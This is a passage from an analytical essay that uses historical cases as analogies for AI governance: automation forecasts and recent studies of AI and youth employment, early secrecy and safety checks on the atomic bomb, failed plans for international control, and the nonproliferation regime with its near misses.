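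New products also create new tasks. Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth, in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (2015), point out that forecasters tend to study existing jobs. That helps them see which occupations may suffer, but tells them much less about occupations that don't exist yet. Forecasters who count only the lost jobs will therefore overestimate unemployment.

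None of these effects is guaranteed. People want only so much food, for instance, so better farm machinery drove workers off the land for good. The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress observed that many Black farm workers in the United States moved to the cities just as machines were eliminating the factory jobs they could have taken.

### Lasting losses in particular places

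Employment in American coal mining fell by 46 per cent between 1947 and 1954, and the commission called Appalachia evidence of the country's failure to cope.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo measured such losses for industrial robots in *Robots and Jobs* (2020). They compared 722 American commuting zones, areas within which people live and work, between 1990 and 2007. Firms might have bought robots in places that were already in trouble for other reasons, so they predicted each zone's exposure from its earlier mix of industries and from how fast the same industries had adopted robots in Europe. Local conditions in America could hardly have affected European adoption.

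They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.4 percentage points, and wages by about 0.8 per cent, relative to less exposed areas. After allowing for other areas' gains from cheaper goods, they put the national fall in the share of people in work at 0.2 percentage points, or roughly three jobs per robot, and the fall in wages at 0.42 per cent. The local estimates are firmer because the national figures depend on a model of trade between areas. Other local employers did not make up for the lost jobs over the period.

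Forecasts for the whole economy did worse. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, in *The Future of Employment* (2013), estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Working with a group of machine-learning researchers, they judged whether each of 70 occupations could be automated, then used an algorithm to extend those judgements to 702 occupations based on descriptions of the skills each required. Over the next ten years, American payrolls grew from about 136 million jobs to about 156 million.

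However, Frey and Osborne had estimated which jobs machines might become technically able to do, not how many jobs would be lost. Much of the public discussion ignored the difference. Their method also treated each occupation as either wholly automatable or not. When Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn (2016) looked instead at the varied tasks of individual workers, they put the share of American jobs at high risk at 9 per cent. The second of Frey and Osborne's two decades runs until 2033, so their estimate cannot yet be fully judged.

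### AI and employment in 2026

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the most closely watched study of AI and jobs, found no widespread job losses in American payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at the firms in the study rose by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

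Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. If the exposed group had kept pace, its employment would have been at about 110 per cent of its starting level instead of 89, so it fell short by about 19 per cent. Older workers showed no comparable gap. The declines came mainly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and were concentrated where people use AI to replace tasks rather than assist with them.

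Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused this. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys. Their sample also overrepresents large firms.

By contrast, Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined unemployment among all recent graduates in June, July and August 2026, the months when new graduates look for work. They found no significant rise compared with the previous four summers, with older graduates, or with young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not searching for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change the result.

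Both studies could be right. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a shop job instead is not counted in the exposed occupation, but is not unemployed either. And if AI began to reduce hiring in 2023, comparing 2026 with the preceding few years would understate the effect.

Remote work is the main rival explanation for the decline in junior hiring. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) quotes the Harvard economist David Deming, who dates the decline to about six months before ChatGPT and suspects that firms are reluctant to train beginners remotely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap they found persists after accounting for remote work, and that exposed occupations were back near their pre-pandemic position in November 2022 before falling below it. But Fairlie and Wu found some sign that unemployment in 2026 was linked to remote work, so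 Deming's explanation remains plausible. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen among young people with and without degrees, although graduates do more of the work that AI can affect. This suggests that the job market is weaker overall, but AI could still be contributing.

Results from other countries disagree as well:

- **France:** Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, found in October 2026 that firms making heavy use of AI had not changed their total employment differently from other firms. But according to Bertheau (2026), in *Après ChatGPT, moins d'embauches pour les juniors, quels risques pour l'avenir ?*, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 had fallen by 28.3 per cent in the most exposed occupations and 7.5 per cent in the least exposed.
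- **Germany:** ABC Color's *Los jóvenes, los primeros en notar el impacto de la IA* (2026) reports a November study by the ifo Institut, an economic research centre in Munich. Full-time employment of 20- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 14 per cent from mid-2022 to early 2026, while total employment there rose by 1.8 per cent.
- **European Union:** the EU agency Eurofound found no disproportionate effect on the young, according to Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026). Occupations that use AI heavily took 30.3 per cent of newly hired young people in 2025, up from 27.7 per cent in 2019.
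- **Canada:** Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that the monthly hiring rate for people under 30 fell from 4 to 3.3 per cent in jobs with little exposure to AI, and only from 3.2 to 3 per cent in jobs where AI might replace people.

Employers rarely cite AI as a reason for not hiring beginners. *Jeder dritte Personalverantwortliche stellt aktuell keine Berufseinsteigenden mehr ein* (ifo Institut, 2026) reports a German survey in which 29 per cent of personnel managers said in December that they were hiring no beginners. Only 4 per cent of those managers gave AI or automation as a reason. Managers may not always know why a junior post no longer seems necessary, but such a low figure makes it hard to blame AI for most of the decline.

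Most likely, AI has begun to reduce entry-level hiring in some occupations, but nobody has yet measured how much of the decline is due to AI rather than the after-effects of the pandemic. That would resemble the robot findings much more than the 1964 forecast. The evidence is also early, since the American payroll data end less than four years after ChatGPT appeared.

### A harm that leaves time to respond

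The record since 1930 favours the exaggeration inference for the specific fear that machines would end work. It gives almost no support to the containment inference, because governments let automation spread and mostly tried to help people adjust to it. Even the reassurance about jobs assumes that people will keep finding tasks they can do better or more cheaply than machines, which Gates has recently doubted.

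Job losses, like car crashes, leave time to learn from mistakes. If unemployment rises, a government can cut taxes or hire people, and if that fails, it can try something else the next year. An engineered epidemic, or an AI system that its developers could no longer control, might not leave time for this. Sixty years of mistaken forecasts about employment are therefore weak evidence about either danger.

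## The atomic bomb and the first attempts to control it, 1933 to 1949

The first people to fear the atomic bomb were physicists who understood how it might work, and several of them later helped build it. They tried to keep the idea secret, checked whether a test might destroy the world, and helped design an international authority that would own the technology. Only the check clearly succeeded. This case is a hard test for the inference that advanced AI will be contained because earlier feared technologies were, since experts gave early warnings and detailed rules had been proposed before a second country had the bomb.

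An atomic bomb works by a chain reaction. When a neutron, an uncharged particle from the core of an atom, strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. Some of these escape or end up in other material. If, on average, more than one of them splits another nucleus, the number of splits grows with every round. If it doubles each time, about eighty rounds will split a kilogram of uranium, in less than a millionth of a second. If exactly one neutron from each split causes another split, the reaction runs steadily, as in a power station.

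### Szilárd's attempts at secrecy

Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933, five years before anyone knew that uranium nuclei could split. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had just dismissed talk of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Szilárd had recently read an H. G. Wells novel about a war fought with atomic weapons, and that he quickly saw the military use of his idea.

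Szilárd applied for a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and gave it to the British Admiralty in 1936 so that it would stay secret. The patent contained little worth hiding, because he knew of no element that would sustain the reaction and the examples he described would not have worked. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. According to Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, suspected him of wanting to make money from the patent, and disliked secrecy on principle. Szilárd predicted that many people would think it premature to act until it was too late. Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, forty-five years later.

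In December 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered fission, the splitting of uranium. It now mattered whether each fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Szilárd, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep research on this question secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilárd recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilárd took it to mean assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

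On 2 February 1939 Szilárd wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, who led the only other group doing similar experiments, that physicists in New York might want to stop publication and that he would cable if they agreed on anything. Weeks passed without a cable, and Joliot's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same and sent their papers to the journal *Physical Review* the day after German troops marched into the rest of Czechoslovakia. Szilárd and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then argued for holding the papers back. Fermi disagreed but accepted the majority's decision.

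Szilárd's friends cabled a fairly practical plan to Paris at the end of March. Physicists would still send papers to journals to secure credit for their discoveries, but the journals would not print them until it seemed safe. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, a group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers, and Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, went along despite doubting that the plan would work.

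Joliot refused. He believed in open science, and his group thought that nuclear power was a much nearer prospect than a bomb. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed for their research. An American news release had also led them to believe, wrongly, that the Washington group had already made the same discovery, so they thought the secret was out.

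On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

One refusal can defeat this kind of secrecy, just as it can defeat a ban on building a technology. Secrecy worked better in 1940, when the war had changed people's minds. Szilárd withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. He also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper that described the easiest route to a bomb, though Turner didn't realise it. The route was to use a reactor to make a new element, later named plutonium.

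In June 1940 Berkeley researchers published a paper in *Physical Review* reporting the first step on that route, because they had not seen the connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within weeks the committee was censoring the whole American field, without government involvement.

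The most important result may have been about graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs very few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilárd suggested keeping the result secret, but agreed when the head of the Columbia group asked him to. German scientists got the measurement wrong, gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Weart thinks publication might have changed the course of the war. Ord is less sure, because Soviet physicists published accurate measurements for graphite and the Germans seem not to have noticed.

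Katja Grace examined Szilárd's record in a 2015 study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she found that several of his predictions were right, but that his patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention. His later efforts kept many sensitive results from being published and probably slowed the German project. The delay may have made little difference, because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

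This verdict seems fair. Once physicists knew about fission, the idea of a chain reaction was easy to have. Fermi, Joliot and the American physicist Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it independently within about a week. Secrecy could protect only measurements and methods, and only until a rival repeated or stole the work.

Szilárd also helped to start the American bomb programme. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb was possible, because they feared that Germany would build one first. Roosevelt set up a committee in response, but Grace found that it does not appear to have caused the programme's later acceleration. Ord gives more of the credit to British scientists, who in 1941 persuaded the Americans that a bomb was practical. The resulting Manhattan Project kept its work from the public, but Soviet spies obtained detailed designs. Ord concludes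 that the scientists who had hoped to prevent an arms race ended up hastening the Soviet bomb.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 a group led by Oppenheimer and Teller was studying a more powerful weapon, in which a fission bomb would provide the heat for fusion, the joining of light nuclei. Teller noticed that the explosion would be hotter than anything that had ever happened on Earth, and wondered whether it might fuse the nitrogen in the air or the hydrogen in the sea. If the fusion released enough heat to ignite the air around it, the reaction would spread across the planet, and a single test could kill everyone. Oppenheimer took this to his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking it would be better to live under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

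Whether the air would burn depends on an energy balance. Hot nitrogen gains energy when its nuclei fuse and loses energy as radiation. The heat passes to electrons, which give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei, and the X-rays carry the energy away. Nitrogen is a bad fuel on both counts. Each nucleus has seven times the electric charge of a hydrogen nucleus, so two of them repel each other strongly and rarely fuse, while the same charge makes passing electrons radiate more. Physicists can express the balance as a safety factor:

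safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy gained per second

The reaction can spread only if this number falls below 1. Calculations in 1942 convinced Teller and the others that it would not, and that the danger had seemed real only because Teller's assumptions were so cautious. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller gave the full argument in an August 1946 report. According to its summary, reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the reaction would lose more energy to radiation than it produced, whatever the temperature of the air.

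The safety factor falls as the air gets hotter. Its lowest value in the report is about 1.6, at more than a hundred billion degrees, roughly a thousand times hotter than the inside of a fission bomb. The three physicists calculated that a bomb would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, the size of a cube ten metres on each side, to reach that temperature. Even then, the electrons would lose additional energy by colliding with light, an effect that Compton himself had discovered.

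The answer depended on several things the physicists could not fully check. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse at such temperatures, so they assumed a deliberately high rate. This made the result safer, but it could not rule out a reaction they had failed to think of. The report recommended further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. It appeared a year after the first test, which took place in July 1945. James Conant, a senior official on the project, watched that test and briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire when the flash lasted longer than he expected.

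Accounts of this episode often cite a probability of three in a million, which comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton in 1959. She wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been greater than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem in 1942, publicly rejected the story in 1976, saying there had never been any such chance.

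Bethe's account fits the surviving calculation better, because the 1946 report compares gains and losses of energy and contains no probability. Compton may have named three in a million as the highest risk he would accept, and Buck may have mistaken that limit for a calculated result. Even as a limit, it is not obviously cautious. With about 2.3 billion people alive, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to an expected 7,000 deaths or so.

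Physicists and some of their critics still disagree about whether the check was good enough. *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* reproduces an interview in which Bethe agrees that he was completely certain at the time of the test. It argues that the physicists behaved responsibly by doing the calculation and reviewing it together. Ord objects that wartime secrecy ruled out any outside review, and that the people doing the calculation wanted the bomb to go ahead. He would have had a second team make the strongest case against the test.

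Ord's main evidence is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers expected an explosion equal to 5 million tons of TNT and got three times as much, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing. They were making a best guess at the yield, whereas the 1946 report assumed a high fusion rate to find the worst case, which gave it more margin for error. But both calculations could be wrong if they left out a reaction, so Bethe's certainty was probably stronger than the evidence justified.

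The German programme seems to have been less careful. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that he asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a fission reaction might continue without limit and got no final answer.

Teller feared a catastrophe that had never happened, but physicists could show that his fear was unfounded because well-understood physics let them estimate the danger regardless of how frightened anyone was. For this one fear, the exaggeration inference is right. The physicists also feared that governments would race each other to build bombs, and they had no similar way to estimate that risk.

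### Plans for international control

In 1944 Bohr urged Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin negotiating before anyone used it. He thought an arms race would otherwise follow. Accounts differ on how close he came to succeeding. Ord writes that he persuaded Roosevelt before Churchill blocked the idea. Zaidi and Dafoe write in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that Bohr wrongly believed he had made an impression, and that Roosevelt mainly came away thinking Bohr might be a security risk. Ord points out that the proposal would have given away little, because Soviet spies were already passing on the secrets it would have revealed.

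In September 1944 two senior US government science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, told the Secretary of War that other countries could catch up within four years. They recommended sharing scientific information and setting up international inspections.

In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck and including Szilárd, made a similar case in the Franck Report. They argued that the United States could not prevent an arms race by keeping the science secret or by buying up the world's uranium. They thought a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that any agreement needed, so they proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place before representatives of other countries. As possible controls, they suggested rationing uranium or tracking where every pound of it went. A panel of four leading scientists, among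 them Oppenheimer and Fermi, replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later.

State Department consultants, with Oppenheimer as their leading scientist, wrote the most detailed plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946. It was named after Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, the officials who oversaw the work. The report started from the premise that inspection alone would fail. The same uranium and many of the same plants can serve either a power station or a bomb, so inspectors would have to work out what each government intended to do with them.

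The consultants proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations own and run every uranium mine and refinery, and every plant that could produce material for a bomb. Governments would not be allowed to mine uranium, so inspectors who found one doing so would not have to guess the purpose of the mining. Countries could still run power stations and do research with licences and fuel from the authority. The authority would also research weapons itself, so that its staff would know what to look for.

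The plan provided no military force to enforce it. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the consultants relied on openness and cooperation, with no immediate punishment for violations. They proposed spreading the authority's plants among many countries in a rough balance. If the agreement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory, no country would begin the arms race with a large lead, and all of them would see it starting.

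The plan depended partly on the consultants' belief that the authority could "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another form of the same element that would make it unsuitable for bombs. They admitted that a country with enough skill could reverse this, and other scientists soon criticised the idea as impractical. Denaturing has never worked well enough to make fuel safe, so giving fuel to national power stations was riskier than the report suggested.

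### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present an American plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and made important changes to it. He opened his speech on 14 June 1946 by telling the commission that its choice was "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival plan five days later.

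| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines and refineries | The authority owns and runs them | Private industry runs them, under licence or inspection | No international ownership |
| Plants that could supply a bomb | The authority owns and runs them | The authority owns or manages them | No international ownership |
| Checking | The authority inspects licensed civilian plants | The same, after a survey of national resources | A UN committee watches over the treaty |
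| Penalties | No automatic punishment | Swift and certain punishment, possibly atomic attack | Each country's own laws decide |
| Security Council veto | Left open | No veto on atomic matters | Veto stays |
| American bombs | Gradual transfer to the authority | The United States gives them up at the end | Owners destroy them within three months |

The Soviet Union objected mainly to the order of the steps in the Baruch Plan. The plan began with a survey of uranium and other resources, including those on Soviet territory, while the United States kept its bombs and its secrets until later stages. If the Americans then withdrew, they would have learned where Soviet uranium was and given up almost nothing. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, made the same criticism. He said that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that the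 plan required it to show both before the Americans decided whether to continue.

Soviet leaders also saw foreign inspectors as a security threat, and Stalin opposed admitting them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. That was a reasonable reading, since accepting the plan would have meant stopping the Soviet bomb programme before it had produced a bomb, while American scientists would still have known how to build one.

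Baruch spent much of the negotiation on the veto, which allowed the Soviet Union to block action by the Security Council. He wanted to prevent any country from vetoing its own punishment. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto was beside the point, because the other countries could punish a great power for breaking the treaty only by going to war, and a veto would not stop them. Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto on punishment was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

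The Soviet plan was no easier to accept, because it required the United States to destroy its bombs within three months and relied on each government to punish its own violations. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians think the Soviet government never expected agreement and proposed the plan mainly as propaganda.

In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the Baruch Plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote amounted to a defeat, because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which could still block it in the Security Council. Talks continued without result, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952, according to *you need to know about the baruch plan*.

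### Why the plans failed

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* calls the plan an early, serious attempt at control. That description fits the work of the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants, who by all indications believed their scheme could succeed, but it fits the negotiations less well. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that by mid-1946 the American government had lost whatever hope it had and, like the Soviet government, was negotiating mainly for propaganda. Both countries continued their bomb programmes throughout the talks.

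Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several obstacles might have been enough to prevent agreement. The hardest to remove was a conflict between openness and security. Inspections thorough enough to convince the Americans there was no secret Soviet bomb programme would also have shown them Soviet military weaknesses. Moving in stages did not solve this, because only the Americans had bombs, so whichever side went first took the greater risk.

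American officials were also less interested in a deal than the scientists were. With fewer troops after the war, they relied on the bomb to deter a Soviet attack on Western Europe, and most of them expected the United States to be the only country with the bomb for many years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the uranium and the precision industry to catch up soon. Secrecy made such errors worse. In January 1946 American war planners assumed they had 196 bombs when the country had about seven. The public believed there was a single "atomic secret" to protect, although scientists kept explaining that the basic physics was already in print.

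After August 1945, Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. If so, no change to Baruch's terms would have rescued the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe accept that better-informed policymaking would probably have made no difference. They can imagine success only in a very different world, such as one where Stalin had died in 1945 or the two countries had been equally strong. They caution that this is a single case and that much less is known about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

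The evidence about Stalin counts less against Bohr's proposal, because Bohr wanted to approach him in 1944, before the United States had used the bomb and before relations had deteriorated so far. There is no good way to tell whether an earlier offer would have succeeded. Stalin already knew about the project from his spies and might have taken the information and continued his own bomb program.

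The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, within a year of the date Bush and Conant had predicted in 1944 but to the surprise of most American intelligence and military planners. By then the United States had more than 100 bombs, up from fewer than 20 in 1947. The scientists' fear of an arms race had come true, so the exaggeration inference fails here, and up to 1949 the containment inference fails too. The attempt to stop anyone from building the bomb had failed by 1945, and the American monopoly lasted only four more years. Foresight and a detailed plan were not enough, because the two governments that had to accept the plan each preferred to have the bomb. The treaties that later limited nuclear weapons came only after both governments had them.

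## Limits on nuclear weapons, 1949 to 2026

When governments agreed on the first lasting limits on nuclear weapons in 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France already had the bomb. It was too late to stop anyone from building it, so the limits had the more modest aims of keeping the number of nuclear-armed countries small and keeping those countries from using their weapons. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than American leaders feared in the 1960s, and nobody has used one in war since Nagasaki. This is probably the best historical evidence that people can contain a dangerous technology, but its strength depends on how well we can show that the limits, rather than luck or something else, produced the result.

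### How the limits work

The hardest part of making an atomic bomb is getting the material. A bomb needs either plutonium, which comes from reactors, or uranium with far more uranium-235 than natural ore contains. Producing either one takes plants that are hard to build and fairly hard to hide. The material is therefore a chokepoint, and much of the effort to stop the bomb from spreading goes into monitoring it.

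The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and now a model for some proposals to govern AI, does most of the watching. Unlike the authority that the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed in 1946, it does not own the world's uranium mines and plants. Instead it audits them, through checks known as safeguards. A government declares its nuclear material and records whatever enters or leaves each plant. Inspectors count and weigh the material, take samples, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. For each period they calculate:

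material unaccounted for = opening stock + material received or produced − material shipped out − closing stock

The answer should be close to zero. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for a bomb. It aims to detect the loss of that much ready-to-use material within about a month.

If a large plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, its accounts could be out by 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, even if nobody has stolen any. Inspectors therefore need the cameras and seals to detect thefts too small to show up in the accounts.

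The accounts also cover only what a government declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a secret bomb programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that lets inspectors ask to see undeclared places and test dust for traces of uranium and plutonium.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water. It allows underground tests because American and Soviet negotiators could not agree on how many inspections it would take to tell a small test from an earthquake. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which had frightened the public in the 1950s, but the superpowers kept testing underground for decades. It did less to stop new countries from getting the bomb. France and China refused to sign, and a simple uranium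 bomb doesn't need a test. The United States dropped one on Hiroshima without having tried the design. A 1996 treaty would ban all nuclear tests but has never entered into force.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is a bargain between countries with the bomb and countries without it. The five that had tested one before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons for the time being, but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire the bomb and to accept IAEA safeguards, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty has 191 parties, according to *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (Lederer, 2026). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Any member can leave on three months' notice. If a country cheats, the IAEA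 can do little except report it to the UN Security Council, where each of the five has a veto.

In 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters of nuclear equipment then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree not to sell certain items unless the buyer accepts safeguards on them. Smugglers have evaded these controls. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, who had taken centrifuge designs from his employer in the Netherlands, sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

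Security guarantees give countries less reason to want nuclear weapons. The United States promises to defend Japan, South Korea and its NATO allies, so they have less need for their own. Deterrence is meant to restrain governments that already have nuclear weapons. If each side could still retaliate after an attack, neither would gain by striking first. Each side therefore has to protect some of its weapons, for instance on submarines, but the United States and Russia also keep many missiles ready to launch. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the annual summary from a peace research institute in Stockholm, estimates that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert. This readiness makes a false alarm much more dangerous, because leaders may have only minutes to find out whether an attack is real.

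### Kennedy's forecast and what happened

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that by the 1970s "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have nuclear weapons. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) counts only ten nations that have ever acquired them and calls this an unequivocal success of governance.

Kennedy gave his warning while arguing for a test ban. According to a digest of his news conference by Realtime1960s, he predicted ten nuclear nations by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 if there was no agreement. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the test ban less than five months later, so the fact that far fewer countries got nuclear weapons doesn't show that he was wrong about what would happen without one.

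| Year | Kennedy's forecast without a test ban | Countries with nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | – | 4 |
| 1970 | 10 | 6 |
| 1975 | 15 to 20 | 7 |
| 2026 | – | 9 |

The actual numbers include Israel, which has never admitted to having the bomb but probably had it by 1967, and India from its nuclear explosion in 1974. The test ban can hardly explain the whole gap, because it did little to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Vermeer writes that dozens of countries could build or acquire nuclear weapons, so most of the countries that could have them have chosen not to.

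South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear bombs and then given them up. It made six in secret from the late 1970s, dismantled them in 1990 and 1991, joined the NPT, and in 1993 admitted to the programme. The government disarmed for political and security reasons, not because inspectors forced it to. Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, and the government was negotiating an end to apartheid and wanted to escape its isolation. Some of its leaders may also have disliked the idea of handing the bombs to a Black majority government. The treaty was useful mainly afterwards, when IAEA inspectors could go through the production records and confirm that all the material was there. Outsiders had suspected a bomb programme but learned how far it had gone only once it was over, which makes the case less reassuring about detection.

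North Korea is the clearest failure. It joined the NPT in 1985, and in 1992 IAEA inspectors found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. A deal with the United States froze its reactor in 1994 but collapsed in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty the next year and tested a bomb in 2006. It now has about 60 warheads and enough material for at least 30 more, according to SIPRI.

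The safeguards had thus given fourteen years' warning. Governments tried sanctions and bargaining but were unwilling to use force, partly because North Korean artillery could hit Seoul. Critics of the Baruch Plan had worried about punishing a great power, but here no government would accept the consequences of using force against even a small country.

### Treaties, alliances and cost

In *No Consensus, Again*, Bandarra (2026) credits the NPT with a central role in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The timing is consistent with this. Five countries acquired the bomb in the nineteen years to 1964, and only five more in the sixty-two years since.

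But countries choose whether to sign a treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out because they wanted to keep the option of a bomb, while many members did not want one anyway. The many countries that kept their promise are therefore weak evidence that the promise restrained them. Members that tried to cheat are more informative. Iraq, Libya and North Korea all worked towards a bomb while belonging to the NPT, and only North Korea got one. However, war ended Iraq's programme, and Libya gave up its own in 2003 after years of sanctions and the seizure of a shipment of centrifuge parts, so the treaty does not fully explain why those two never got a bomb.

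Alliances explain some countries' decisions about nuclear weapons better. South Korea and Taiwan both worked towards a bomb in the 1970s and backed down under pressure from the United States, which protected them. A threat to withdraw that protection must have worried them much more than a report to the Security Council. But Britain and France built bombs even though they were American allies, and Sweden gave up its nuclear weapons programme without belonging to any alliance.

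Recent events in Europe suggest that security guarantees from allies help keep countries from building their own nuclear weapons. SIPRI reports that in 2025, as American relations with allies worsened, Germany and several other European countries showed interest in nuclear arrangements with France and Britain to supplement those with the United States. Countries that had held back only because of a treaty would have had less reason to look for another protector.

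Cost was once a serious barrier to building nuclear weapons. The Manhattan Project spent about $2 billion at 1940s prices, mostly on plants to make uranium-235 and plutonium. The cost and difficulty of making these materials are a good explanation of why no terrorist group has a bomb. They don't explain why Germany and Japan, which could easily have paid for bombs, have not built any, while Pakistan and North Korea have done so despite being poor.

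These causes probably reinforced each other. Because the material takes years to produce, the United States had time to find out about its allies' projects and object. Inspections also helped some rivals hold back together without fearing that the other was secretly ahead. Argentina and Brazil, for example, agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear plants. Nobody can say how many nuclear powers there would be without the NPT, but I expect more than today's nine and fewer than Kennedy's 25.

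If American pressure was the main reason nuclear weapons spread to only a few countries, that outcome depended on a very powerful country that already had them and wanted few others to get them.

### Near misses

The few countries that have nuclear weapons can still start a nuclear war or set off a bomb by accident. On 24 January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, each as powerful as 3.8 million tons of TNT. One came down by parachute and went through most of the steps that lead to an explosion. It did not explode, because the crew's cockpit switch was still set to "safe". A government weapons engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969 concluded that this single low-voltage switch had prevented a disaster, and thought that a short circuit during the break-up could plausibly have armed the bomb.

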